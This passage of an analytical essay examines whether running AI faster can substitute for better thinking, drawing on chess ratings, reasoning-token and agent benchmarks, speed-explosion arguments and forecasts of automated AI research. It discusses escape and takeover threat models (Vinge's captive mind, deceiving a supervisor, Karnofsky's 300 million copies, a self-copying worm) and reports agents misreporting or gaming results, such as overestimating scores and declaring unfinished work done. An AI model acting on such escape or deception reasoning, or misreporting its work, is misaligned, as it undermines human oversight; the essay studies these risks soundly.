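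In the persuasion example, the system writes 150 words, and the other person reads them and types a 40-word reply, all at the ordinary speeds given earlier. Beyond 10x, nearly all the time left is spent on the other person's reading and typing. A 100x system gets almost three hours of thinking in that time, so its next message can be very well prepared, but the person may still want to sleep on the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but their prediction is about the quality of persuasion, not its speed.

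In the biology example, a human-speed researcher completes 13 rounds of the experiment in a year, a 10x system about 24 and a 100x system about 26. Experiments on animals often take months, and those on people can take years. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, which was unusually quick. Amodei thinks two months would have been possible, but he allows about a year to take a drug through the whole process, even with powerful AI.

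Factories gain the least. In the example, going from 10x to 100x saves about 16 days out of two and a half years. Nobody has measured how long a fast AI takes to build a factory, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumed split between design and construction. Better planning could also shorten construction, by ordering parts earlier or avoiding rework. Robots that worked faster than builders would help more, but they would have to be made first, and concrete would still take time to set.

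## Whether more speed can replace better thinking

Some work, such as proving a theorem, involves no waiting for deliveries or cell cultures. A system that runs 100 times faster than a person could put a century of thought into one theorem within a year, but that helps only if a century of thinking at its level can produce the proof.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that more speed could always replace better thinking. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would require a better kind of mind, though he found it hard to say what that would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". At 100 times normal speed, the dog would live those years in ten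 calendar years, presumably without gaining any such insight.

Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs much faster, could be dangerous. He imagined being locked in his house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than he did. Over several years of his own time, he could come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at that speed, it would experience three weeks as more than 57,000 years.

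### Time, notes and tools

The opposite view is that any mind above a certain level of generality can reach any result that a better one can, given enough time, notes and tools. A dog is below that level, so Vinge's example wouldn't apply to people or human-level AI.

History offers some support for the idea that more speed can replace better thinking. Human brains have probably changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet people went from stone tools to particle physics by writing things down and building instruments. But this took billions of people with different ideas, so it doesn't show what one mind could do alone.

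More thinking may also bring less and less insight. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* informally counted important advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and said each publishable experiment was much harder than the last. Although the count concerns the number of scientists rather than their speed, a fast system would face the same harder problems.

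Computer science also supports the optimistic view, at least in principle. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a very simple machine, modelled on a clerk with pencil and paper, can do any calculation that a modern computer can. If a better mind is a computer program, a clerk could work through it by hand. But a clerk doing one operation a second, without breaks, would need about 4,400 years for the 140 billion operations that a 70-billion-weight language model uses to produce a single token. A clerk working 100 times faster would need about 44 years. Somebody would also have to supply the program, and the clerk might not understand the answer.

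Vinge's example applies to people only if some ideas are beyond a human-level mind however long it thinks, as algebra is beyond a dog. Those who think more speed can replace better thinking have to assume that notes can make up for a limited memory, that the mind can recognise a good idea when it has one, and that the time needed isn't absurdly long.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about the first of those assumptions. People can keep only about four or five things in mind at once, and one commenter suggested that a sheet of paper largely solves this. Another thought it depends on what the mind does with the items. Nine items have 3.6 times as many pairs to compare as five, but about 3,000 times as many possible orders to consider. A five-item mind running 100 times faster might therefore keep up with a nine-item mind when comparing pairs, but not when considering every order.

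In a simple model, the benefit of extra speed depends heavily on the system's starting ability. Suppose a system has a fixed chance of finding the answer on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and it always knows when it has succeeded. A 100x system makes a hundred attempts in the time a human-speed system makes one.

| Chance of success per attempt | At 1x | At 10x | At 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
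| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Running a mind faster lets it make more attempts at a problem in the same time, but this doesn't help if no attempt could succeed. Vernor Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed, which he doubted would ever produce human insight. Even if a human-level mind always has some chance of success, a chance of one in a million per attempt rises to only about one in 10,000 when the mind runs 100 times faster and makes 100 attempts in the time of one.

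Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so a fast system that can't solve a problem may be able to design a better system that can. Vinge likewise allowed that a dog's mind might achieve more if it were "cleverly rewired" before being sped up. A dog couldn't do the rewiring itself, but a human-level AI might. Until it succeeds, it can directly solve only the problems within its present ability.

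There is also no general rule for how much extra speed makes up for lower-quality thinking. Grace suggested imagining a separate curve for each task, showing how performance rises with speed, the number of thinkers or quality. She pointed out that it isn't clear what multiplying quality by ten would mean. The trade-off has to be measured on particular tasks, and some of the oldest measurements come from chess.

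### Thinking time in chess

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 rating points, enough for an expected score of 80 percent against the weaker program. A hundredfold increase would add 484 points, for an expected score of 94 percent. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had estimated 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. The 242-point figure also includes gains from better software, which improved as machines got faster.

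Hobbyists have tested individual chess programs by changing only the thinking time. In *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess, one such test found that the first doubling added 144 rating points and the second added 133. Part of this decline comes from the rating system. A participant in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* explains that strong programs draw more games, which hides some of the improvement.

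Each doubling of a game-playing program's speed brings roughly the same gain, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), because the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead. If each additional move multiplies the positions by six, a program running 100 times faster can look only two or three moves further ahead.

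The evidence from people is less clear. Magnus Carlsen won his 2018 world championship match in faster tiebreak games, with a quarter of the usual thinking time. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) says he plausibly played better in them than in the twelve slow games, but that is one player in one match. In slow games, players are about two percentage points less likely to find the best move for each extra minute they spend, according to *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*. The extra thinking probably doesn't cause the worse moves. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* suggests that players spend longer on harder positions, and finds that they blunder more when short of time. Players in a hurry also tend to choose safer moves, according to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025).

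Chess ratings give a rough idea of how much speed is needed to make up for a large gap in ability. An average club player is rated around 1500 and a grandmaster above 2500. If the club player gained as much from extra time as programs have gained from computing power, the player would need about 14,000 times as much thinking time to close a gap of 1,000 points. A hundred times as much would close a little less than half of it. People may well gain less, since a club player who misjudges a type of position can still misjudge it after hours of thought.

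### More reasoning tokens

Language models show a similar pattern. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tested a model with 36 billion weights on 456 hard programming problems. The model writes a solution and then judges it eight times. If any judgement is negative, the model uses a criticism to revise its solution, for up to 16 rounds. The largest version runs 16 such chains side by side and picks the solution with the most favourable judgements.

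| Method | Tokens per problem | Compared with one answer | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60,000 | 1 | 34% | 155 |
| One chain of revisions | 500,000 | 8 times | 55% | 251 |
| 16 chains of revisions | 7.6 million | 127 times | 61% | 278 |

A 10x system could write about 600,000 tokens in the time a human-speed system takes to write one answer, so it would get roughly 55 percent right. A 100x system could write 6 million and get about 60 percent. The first tenfold increase in speed adds about 21 percentage points, and the next adds about five. About 178 problems remain unsolved even with 127 times as many tokens.

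Revising one solution worked better than making separate attempts with the same number of tokens. At 160,000 tokens, revision reached 49 percent and separate attempts reached 45 percent. After about 500,000 tokens, a single chain stopped improving, and only adding more chains helped. *ParaThinker* (2025) also finds that a single line of reasoning soon stops improving, while several lines go further. Adding the word "Wait" to keep a model thinking helps to some extent, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), but *Does Thinking More always Help?* warns that too much extra thinking can lower accuracy. Zhang's method may have kept working for longer because each revision started from a specific criticism, whereas "Wait" adds no information. One fast system could use both methods by working through the 16 chains one after another.

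Zhang and colleagues also measured how far extra attempts could replace better training. An early version of the model solved about 20 percent of the problems with one attempt. With 256 attempts, it solved nearly 60 percent at least once. A better-trained version solved slightly more than that with 16 attempts, though its attempts were longer, and 73 percent with 256. On this test, 16 times as many attempts didn't quite make up for the difference in training.

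### Longer runs on engineering and research

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, compared people and AI agents on research engineering tasks. The agents made quick early progress and did better when both had little time, but people gained more from each extra hour and overtook them when both had a lot.

Later agents make better use of long runs. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. It then repeated the tests with limits as short as 1/128 of the originals. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result. The table shows results for four of the models.

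| Model | 1/128 of the time | 1/32 | 1/8 | Full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 11.8 |

All six models improved with every doubling of the time limit, but the weaker ones improved slowly. Astra did better with 15 minutes on an eight-hour task than GLM-5.3 did with the full eight hours. If each further doubling added as much to GLM-5.3's score as the last one did, it would reach about 29 with 100 times the full limit, below the 34.1 that Fable 5.2 reached with a quarter of the full limit.

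GLM-5.3 might not use the extra time. When Cole and colleagues told it that it had 16 hours for the aircraft task instead of eight, it still worked for an hour and a half and scored the same. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again.

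At the longer limits, the two Claude models also spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish, so not all of the extra hours were thinking time. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent had to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit went from 45 minutes to three hours, because it could try the tasks on the other model and adjust them. An agent that thought four times as fast for 45 minutes would have gained less, unless the other model ran faster too.

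Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, after which the agent submitted whichever version did better on its own tests. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. It would still have scored 3.4 points higher if the agent had always submitted the short run that was actually better. Long engineering jobs seem to benefit from continuity, so a faster agent would have an advantage over extra copies on such jobs.

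Other recent tests found less benefit from long runs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents mostly stopped improving after about nine hours and spent the rest of their time on retries and similar experiments. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), Astra's success rate rose by only two percentage points between the 20th and the 60th minute, while a model called Qwen3.8 Max gained 30 points. *Into the Unknown* (2026) finds no sign that longer runs produce better research papers, but it mostly compares different agents, and the slowest ones were also among the weakest.

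These tests don't show whether people would still overtake the agents on long tasks. *Buildrix* (2026) does compare recent agents with engineers on eight building-engineering tasks, where the agents averaged 78 points and the engineers 84. But it doesn't measure how much either group would have gained from more time.

### Mistakes that speed repeats

Extra attempts can remove random errors. If a system gets each question wrong 10 percent of the time at random, the majority answer from three attempts is wrong at most 2.8 percent of the time. If it has learned something false and so gets the same 10 percent of questions wrong every time, the error rate is still 10 percent after a hundred attempts.

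More thinking does not fix errors caused by missing knowledge. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini was no more accurate on factual questions when it wrote more than 15 times as many tokens. It made up fewer answers, mainly because it declined to answer more often. Looking up the facts would have helped more.

Extensive checking can also fail to reveal wrong assumptions. In *OWE-Bench*, agents could test their work on examples, but the final score came from cases they hadn't seen. They scored 18 points lower on those cases, and they overestimated their final scores by 21 points on average. One task was to detect faults in machines from their vibrations. Every submission scored perfectly on the example machines, but the average score on new machines was only 33. GPT-6.1 Sol had trained its solution on a simulator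 it had written, which was far easier than the real task. More hours with that simulator would mainly have improved its performance on the simulated machines.

Cole and colleagues also had agents work for another hour on finished solutions to two of the tasks. On average this added half a point, which could be chance. Telling the agents to check every change against the examples made no difference to the score. In 80 of the 92 runs that made a solution worse, the agent's score on the examples had stayed the same or risen, so the agent had no reason from its own tests to return to the earlier version.

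A human-level system at 100x should therefore do best at tasks where it already succeeds occasionally and can quickly tell when it has. Breaking into a computer is often like this, because an attacker learns at once whether a stolen password works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could fail thousands of times and still get in. Deceiving a supervisor for a year is harder to practise. If the system is wrong about what would make the supervisor suspicious, it could work on its plan for a subjective century and discover the mistake only when the supervisor reacts.

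## When fast systems do AI research

Parts of AI research suit a fast system. If a change makes a training program run faster, the system can measure the improvement within minutes, keep the change and try another. A system that improves AI is also working on its own successor, which might do the same work better or sooner. People have argued since the 1960s that this loop could get out of control. A later version of the argument depends entirely on speed, which plays no part in the earliest version.

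### Good's argument and the speed explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

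I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is already better than its designers, so it doesn't directly apply to one that is only as good as they are, however fast it runs. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats the step from human-level AI to something better as a separate premise that needs its own support. He also doesn't count speed alone as greater intelligence.

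The speed explosion needs only human-level AI. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, set out the argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and human-level AI systems then take over the engineers' work. The new engineers run on the computers they design, so each doubling makes them twice as fast. The first doubling takes them two years, the second one year and the third six months. The total is

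2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

so on paper they complete an infinite number of doublings within four years.

The last column of the table adds something that Solomonoff's argument leaves out, six months to manufacture each new generation of chips.

| Doubling | Engineers' speed at the start | Time if design is the only step | Time with six months of manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1x | 2 years | 2.5 years |
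| 2nd | 2x | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 3rd | 4x | 6 months | 1 year |
| 4th | 8x | 3 months | 9 months |
| 5th | 16x | 6.5 weeks | 7.5 months |
| 6th | 32x | 3 weeks | Nearly 7 months |
| 7th | 64x | 11 days | Just over 6 months |
| Total, to reach 128x | | Just under 4 years | About 7.5 years |

Hutter (2012) compares how such an explosion would look to participants and to outside observers. The engineers wouldn't notice their work speeding up, because by their clocks every doubling would still take two years. People outside would see three doublings in the first three and a half years and then four more in less than six months. In the first version, a government that started drafting rules when the engineers reached 8x would have about five and a half months to finish before they reached 128x.

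With manufacturing time included, the doublings still come faster at first but settle at about one every six months. Engineers running at 64x would wait 32 subjective years for each batch of chips. Solomonoff's version also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking, but faster chips have required more and more engineers and money. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 essay as obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

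*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls the time taken by one round of such a loop the generation time. It shows that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Halving it every round is fast enough. If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so the loop cannot run infinitely many times by any fixed date.

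Fast AI research could be dangerous even without infinite growth. In the paper's more realistic scenario, AI progress speeds up until the generation time can't get shorter, then continues steadily at machine speed and eventually levels off. The paper also considers AI that makes research ten times faster but never accelerates it further. Society would then have to absorb a decade of progress every year, which according to the paper would already bring many of the dangers.

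### Speed without intelligence, and intelligence without speed

Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. If each generation of chips runs the same mind twice as fast, after seven generations the mind runs 128 times as fast but thinks no better than the original. Ability could also keep climbing at a constant speed of thought, if each generation of AI is cleverer than the last but takes just as long to design its successor.

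He also combines them in an example where, every two subjective years, a machine designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. After seven generations the machine is 128 times as fast and 1.95 times as intelligent, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale. Without the gains in speed, the same seven generations would take 14 years instead of just under four.

So speed could bring better thinking forward by a decade, provided that the fast system can produce better designs. Chalmers thought the biggest obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms rather than building faster hardware, and recent work on AI research has also focused mostly on software.

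### What makes research accelerate or fade

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) focuses on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost as soon as it exists, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field.

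A simple equation gives the main forces at work:

*g* = *k* × *L*^*a* × *E*^*b* / *A*^*c*

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a given set of chips, and *g* is how fast *A* grows, in percent a year. *L* is research labour, *E* is the computing power available for experiments, and *k* is a constant. The exponents *a* and *b* are usually below 1, because doubling the staff or the chips seldom doubles the progress. The exponent *c* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The equation is a variant of Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which is the starting point for most of the recent work on the subject.

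While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *L* is the AI labour that the chips can supply, so doubling the software's efficiency, *A*, doubles *L*. The extra labour speeds up progress, but ideas also get harder to find, so with the number of chips fixed, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*a* − *c*).

If *a* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, growth becomes about 15 percent faster with every doubling, and after ten doublings it is four times as fast. If *a* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.6, growth falls to a quarter of its starting rate after ten doublings. Chan and colleagues call the ratio *a*/*c* the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

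The equation treats one researcher at 100x speed as equal to a hundred at ordinary speed, which overstates what the hundred would achieve. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that two research teams may make the same discovery, whereas two factories produce twice as many goods as one. He imagines a robot factory that can hire any number of engineers but still can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again. How many researchers a project can use at once depends on its tools for dividing up the work and combining the results. If those tools improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion may come later or turn into steady growth.

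A single fast researcher avoids duplicating work, because it knows what it has already tried. But it can't shorten an experiment whose steps have to happen in order. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and three months would feel like 25 years to a researcher thinking 100 times faster than a person. Companies also can't freely run fewer copies to make each one faster, because of limits on moving data between chips.

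### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare three companies that have the same total computing power but very different amounts of time and staff. The comparison is meant to test people's intuitions about how much faster AI research could go.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
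| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company today | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in years of one H100 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose 200,000 AI researchers each work 50 times as fast as a person. Its 50 years are subjective and pass in one calendar year. The company owns 10 million chips, but each chip seems to run 50 times slower to researchers working at that speed, so the table lists a fiftieth as many. Working around the clock accounts for about a factor of three in the 50x. The remaining factor of about 17 includes some benefit from better coordination, so the speed multiple is about 17x at most.

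Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. NormalCorp has 50 times as much time as SlowCorp, five times the staff and better people. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much time as NormalCorp, 50 times the staff and even better people. So if NormalCorp is at least ten times as productive as SlowCorp, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

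Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to achieve only twice as much as NormalCorp therefore needs to explain why. The same reasoning implies that 800 average engineers could do half as much in a week as 4,000 better ones do in a year, as long as both groups used the same total amount of computing, and few people who have worked on a software project would believe that.

The two steps aren't exactly alike. A person can barely start a research project in a week, so SlowCorp may do worse than you'd expect from the ratio, and Greenblatt and Lifland are willing to give it two weeks. They increase the staff much more in the second step because larger teams are harder to coordinate. They also assume that AutomatedCorp has solved the problem of copies all having the same ideas. Finally, they ask readers to ignore any advantage from 50 years of computer time in a row, since AutomatedCorp can't run a training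 job for five subjective years. It has to fit the job into a tenth of a calendar year on 50 times as many chips.

For their deeper point, they imagine another set of slow aliens, who think 50 times more slowly than we do and have only average researchers, but own as many chips as we do. If the aliens asked how much faster their research would go with researchers like ours, we could tell them from experience that it would go much faster. Unless there is some reason why extra speed stops helping at exactly the pace of human thought, we should expect a similar gain from researchers who are faster than we are.

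The estimate is a guess, and it combines the effects of speed, numbers and quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected only a fivefold gain from their "superhuman coder", which was also fast and numerous. We can't infer from this comparison how much a single researcher working at 17 or 100 times human speed would add.

### Objections from computing power

Human speed could be special because AI companies have adapted to it. A company tends to spend its next dollar on chips or salaries, whichever helps more, and its methods come to suit the resulting mix. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, which needs both land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much would hardly grow more. Similarly, losing most of its researchers' time could cripple an AI company, even though extra time would help it little.

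They doubt that this makes a large difference. Between 2012 and 2025 the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold and the field kept making progress, so progress doesn't seem to depend on keeping the ratio of computing power to staff within a narrow range. A company may also have found the best balance between chips and staff, but it has never been able to choose how fast its staff think, whatever it pays them.

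A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the real limit is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and that this number didn't grow with computing power. Suppose a company can run 200 such experiments a year. If its computing power grows tenfold and its largest models also need ten times as much, it can still run only 200. Researchers who think 100 times faster than people would get a result about every two days, or about every six months of their own thinking time. They would choose each experiment very carefully, but if half of the experiments are wasted today, perfect choices would only double the number of useful ones.

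Greenblatt suggested that fast researchers could work on smaller models instead. Training with a thousandth of the computing power would set them back perhaps four years of progress, but they could run far more experiments at close to full scale and might soon make up the loss. The commenter asked whether anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A model that weak would probably have failed at everything, and researchers would have learned nothing from the experiments.

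Some evidence supports the commenter. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Many improvements therefore seem to pay off only with more computing power. In an extreme version, a model's capability is

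min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is the computing power used to train it. With *T* fixed at 100, improving the software from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Improving it further does nothing until the company gets more chips.

There is little direct evidence on how far researchers can substitute for chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the only attempt to estimate this inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. They don't know whether experiments have to grow that way, since researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones.

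The commenter's objection seems to me the most serious one, in that slow aliens can't answer it. -

 Only experiments can.

### Current estimates

Cunningham and colleagues study whether AI research is already speeding itself up. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, and ask what happens when a company's best model gains one point. The better model makes research more productive, which makes the software more efficient, which in turn raises the next model's score. If that rise is more than one point, progress can keep accelerating without extra staff or chips.

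By their estimates, the next model gains a full point only if the current one raises research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. For the model after it to gain a full point, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point. At that rate, each point gained leads to a little more than half a point in the next model. At 15 percent a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues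 conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

Both numbers could easily be wrong. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. But the 15 percent threshold assumes that *r* is about 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, and at 1.9 the threshold would drop to about 8 percent, just below the engineers' figure. An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

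Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold hasn't been reached, but they focus on what happens once AI does all the research. If *r* stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The two papers are compatible, because AI could speed up research only slightly when it does part of the work and still speed it up greatly if it did all of it.

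The assumption that nothing else gets in the way is a large one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case against a singularity lists search, computation and storage among the things AI progress depends on, any of which could hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary spurts. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, an AI system can at most double the program's efficiency, however quickly it does so. Research on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, may accelerate well before other research.

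Forecasters disagree about how soon AI progress will speed up. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that one broad measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, whose title dates the intelligence explosion to 2027.

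### What AI companies have measured

Most data on AI's share of AI research comes from AI companies themselves. The table gives Anthropic's figures, as Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. report them.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many, spring 2026 |
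| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The last of these comes closest to measuring automated research, and it rose very quickly. Anthropic describes it as the share of the work that Claude "leads". But the company used its own models to rate the work, and a share of the work doesn't measure pace. If 26 percent of a fixed project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. AI could add more than that by doing useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or less if people spend longer checking its work.

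Anthropic's engineers already receive so much code that reviewing it slows them down, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company calls this a case of Amdahl's law. Eight times as many lines of code therefore don't mean eight times as much progress, and the engineers claimed only a fourfold gain.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds this use worthwhile, but the figure doesn't measure the results. OpenAI's models still fail some debugging tasks, drawn from its own research, that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

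None of these figures separates speed from the number of copies. A company could test the difference by giving one fast copy of an AI system and several slower copies the same research problem and the same computing power for experiments, then comparing their results. Trammell proposes a related test, in which growing numbers of agents try to make a small language model train more efficiently and researchers note when the extra agents start repeating one another's work.

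### What faster research would do to the risk

If AI research did become ten times faster, people would have less time to deal with each new ability before the next one arrived. Chan and colleagues think this matters most where harm, unlike protection, can spread by itself. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Defenders might keep up in computer security, where they can use fast AI too.

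Another worry is that people would stop understanding the research. If AI systems run the experiments and write the code, staff have fewer chances to notice a problem and gradually lose the skill to recognise one. A system with bad aims could then pass those aims on to its successors. At ten times the present pace, a fault that takes people six months to find would by then have five years' worth of research built on it.

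Faster research would also make a lead worth more. If a company six months ahead of its rivals sped up tenfold and kept the same lead in calendar time, it would be ahead by five years of work at today's pace. Chan and colleagues fear that a company or government with such an advantage could escape the usual checks on its power. The group includes people from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate this research.

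## Whether human-level ability is already the threshold

If AI could speed up its own development, people need to decide in advance when stricter precautions should begin. Waiting until systems are far cleverer than people may be too late. If the precautions begin at human level, people must also decide whether a fast human-level system needs the same treatment as a slow one. Some writers think human-level ability is dangerous enough because a system that has it is so easy to copy. Others expect AI to pass human level almost without stopping. Still others want a separate limit on speed, or care less about a system's ability than about what it can access.

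### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that even "merely human-level" AI could overpower humanity. He leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this and asks whether they would win if they worked together against people.

His main point is that training a system takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to work like a person. Whoever trained the system could then use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years) or 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent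 more computers.

Speed hardly matters to this argument. If fast copies need no more computation per unit of thinking, the same computing power could run 3 million copies at 100 times human speed, and they would do the same 300 million years of work in a year.

The estimated number of copies depends on rough guesses. If training took a thousandth as much computing and each copy needed the same amount to run, the developer could run only about 300,000 copies for a year. Copies may also become expensive. In *Import AI 467*, Clark reports an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an H100 chip able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year. This is 15 times the chip's recent rental price, so a hostile system would have to outbid many other customers for chips.

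Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find a way to prevent people from switching the computers off, perhaps with the help of human allies. He also does not think that running only a few copies would be safe, because one system could copy itself and would face little competition for server space.

A prototype computer worm, also described by Clark, shows that copying doesn't require human-level ability. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built it around a language model small enough to run on one chip. The worm found a weakness in about 80 percent of cases, exploited the weakness in 53 percent of those, and copied itself in 88 percent of the cases where the exploit worked, so it succeeded about 37 percent of the time overall. The researchers had given it ready-made tools for copying, so a model that had to write its own might do worse.

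The most serious objection concerns Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs want to defeat people. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes a similar argument, that advanced AI would be like a second and more powerful species on Earth, but calls it "very far from airtight". He points out that people would build this species themselves. Developers can train and test a system before they copy it, and 300 million copies of a well-behaved system would give people a very large workforce.

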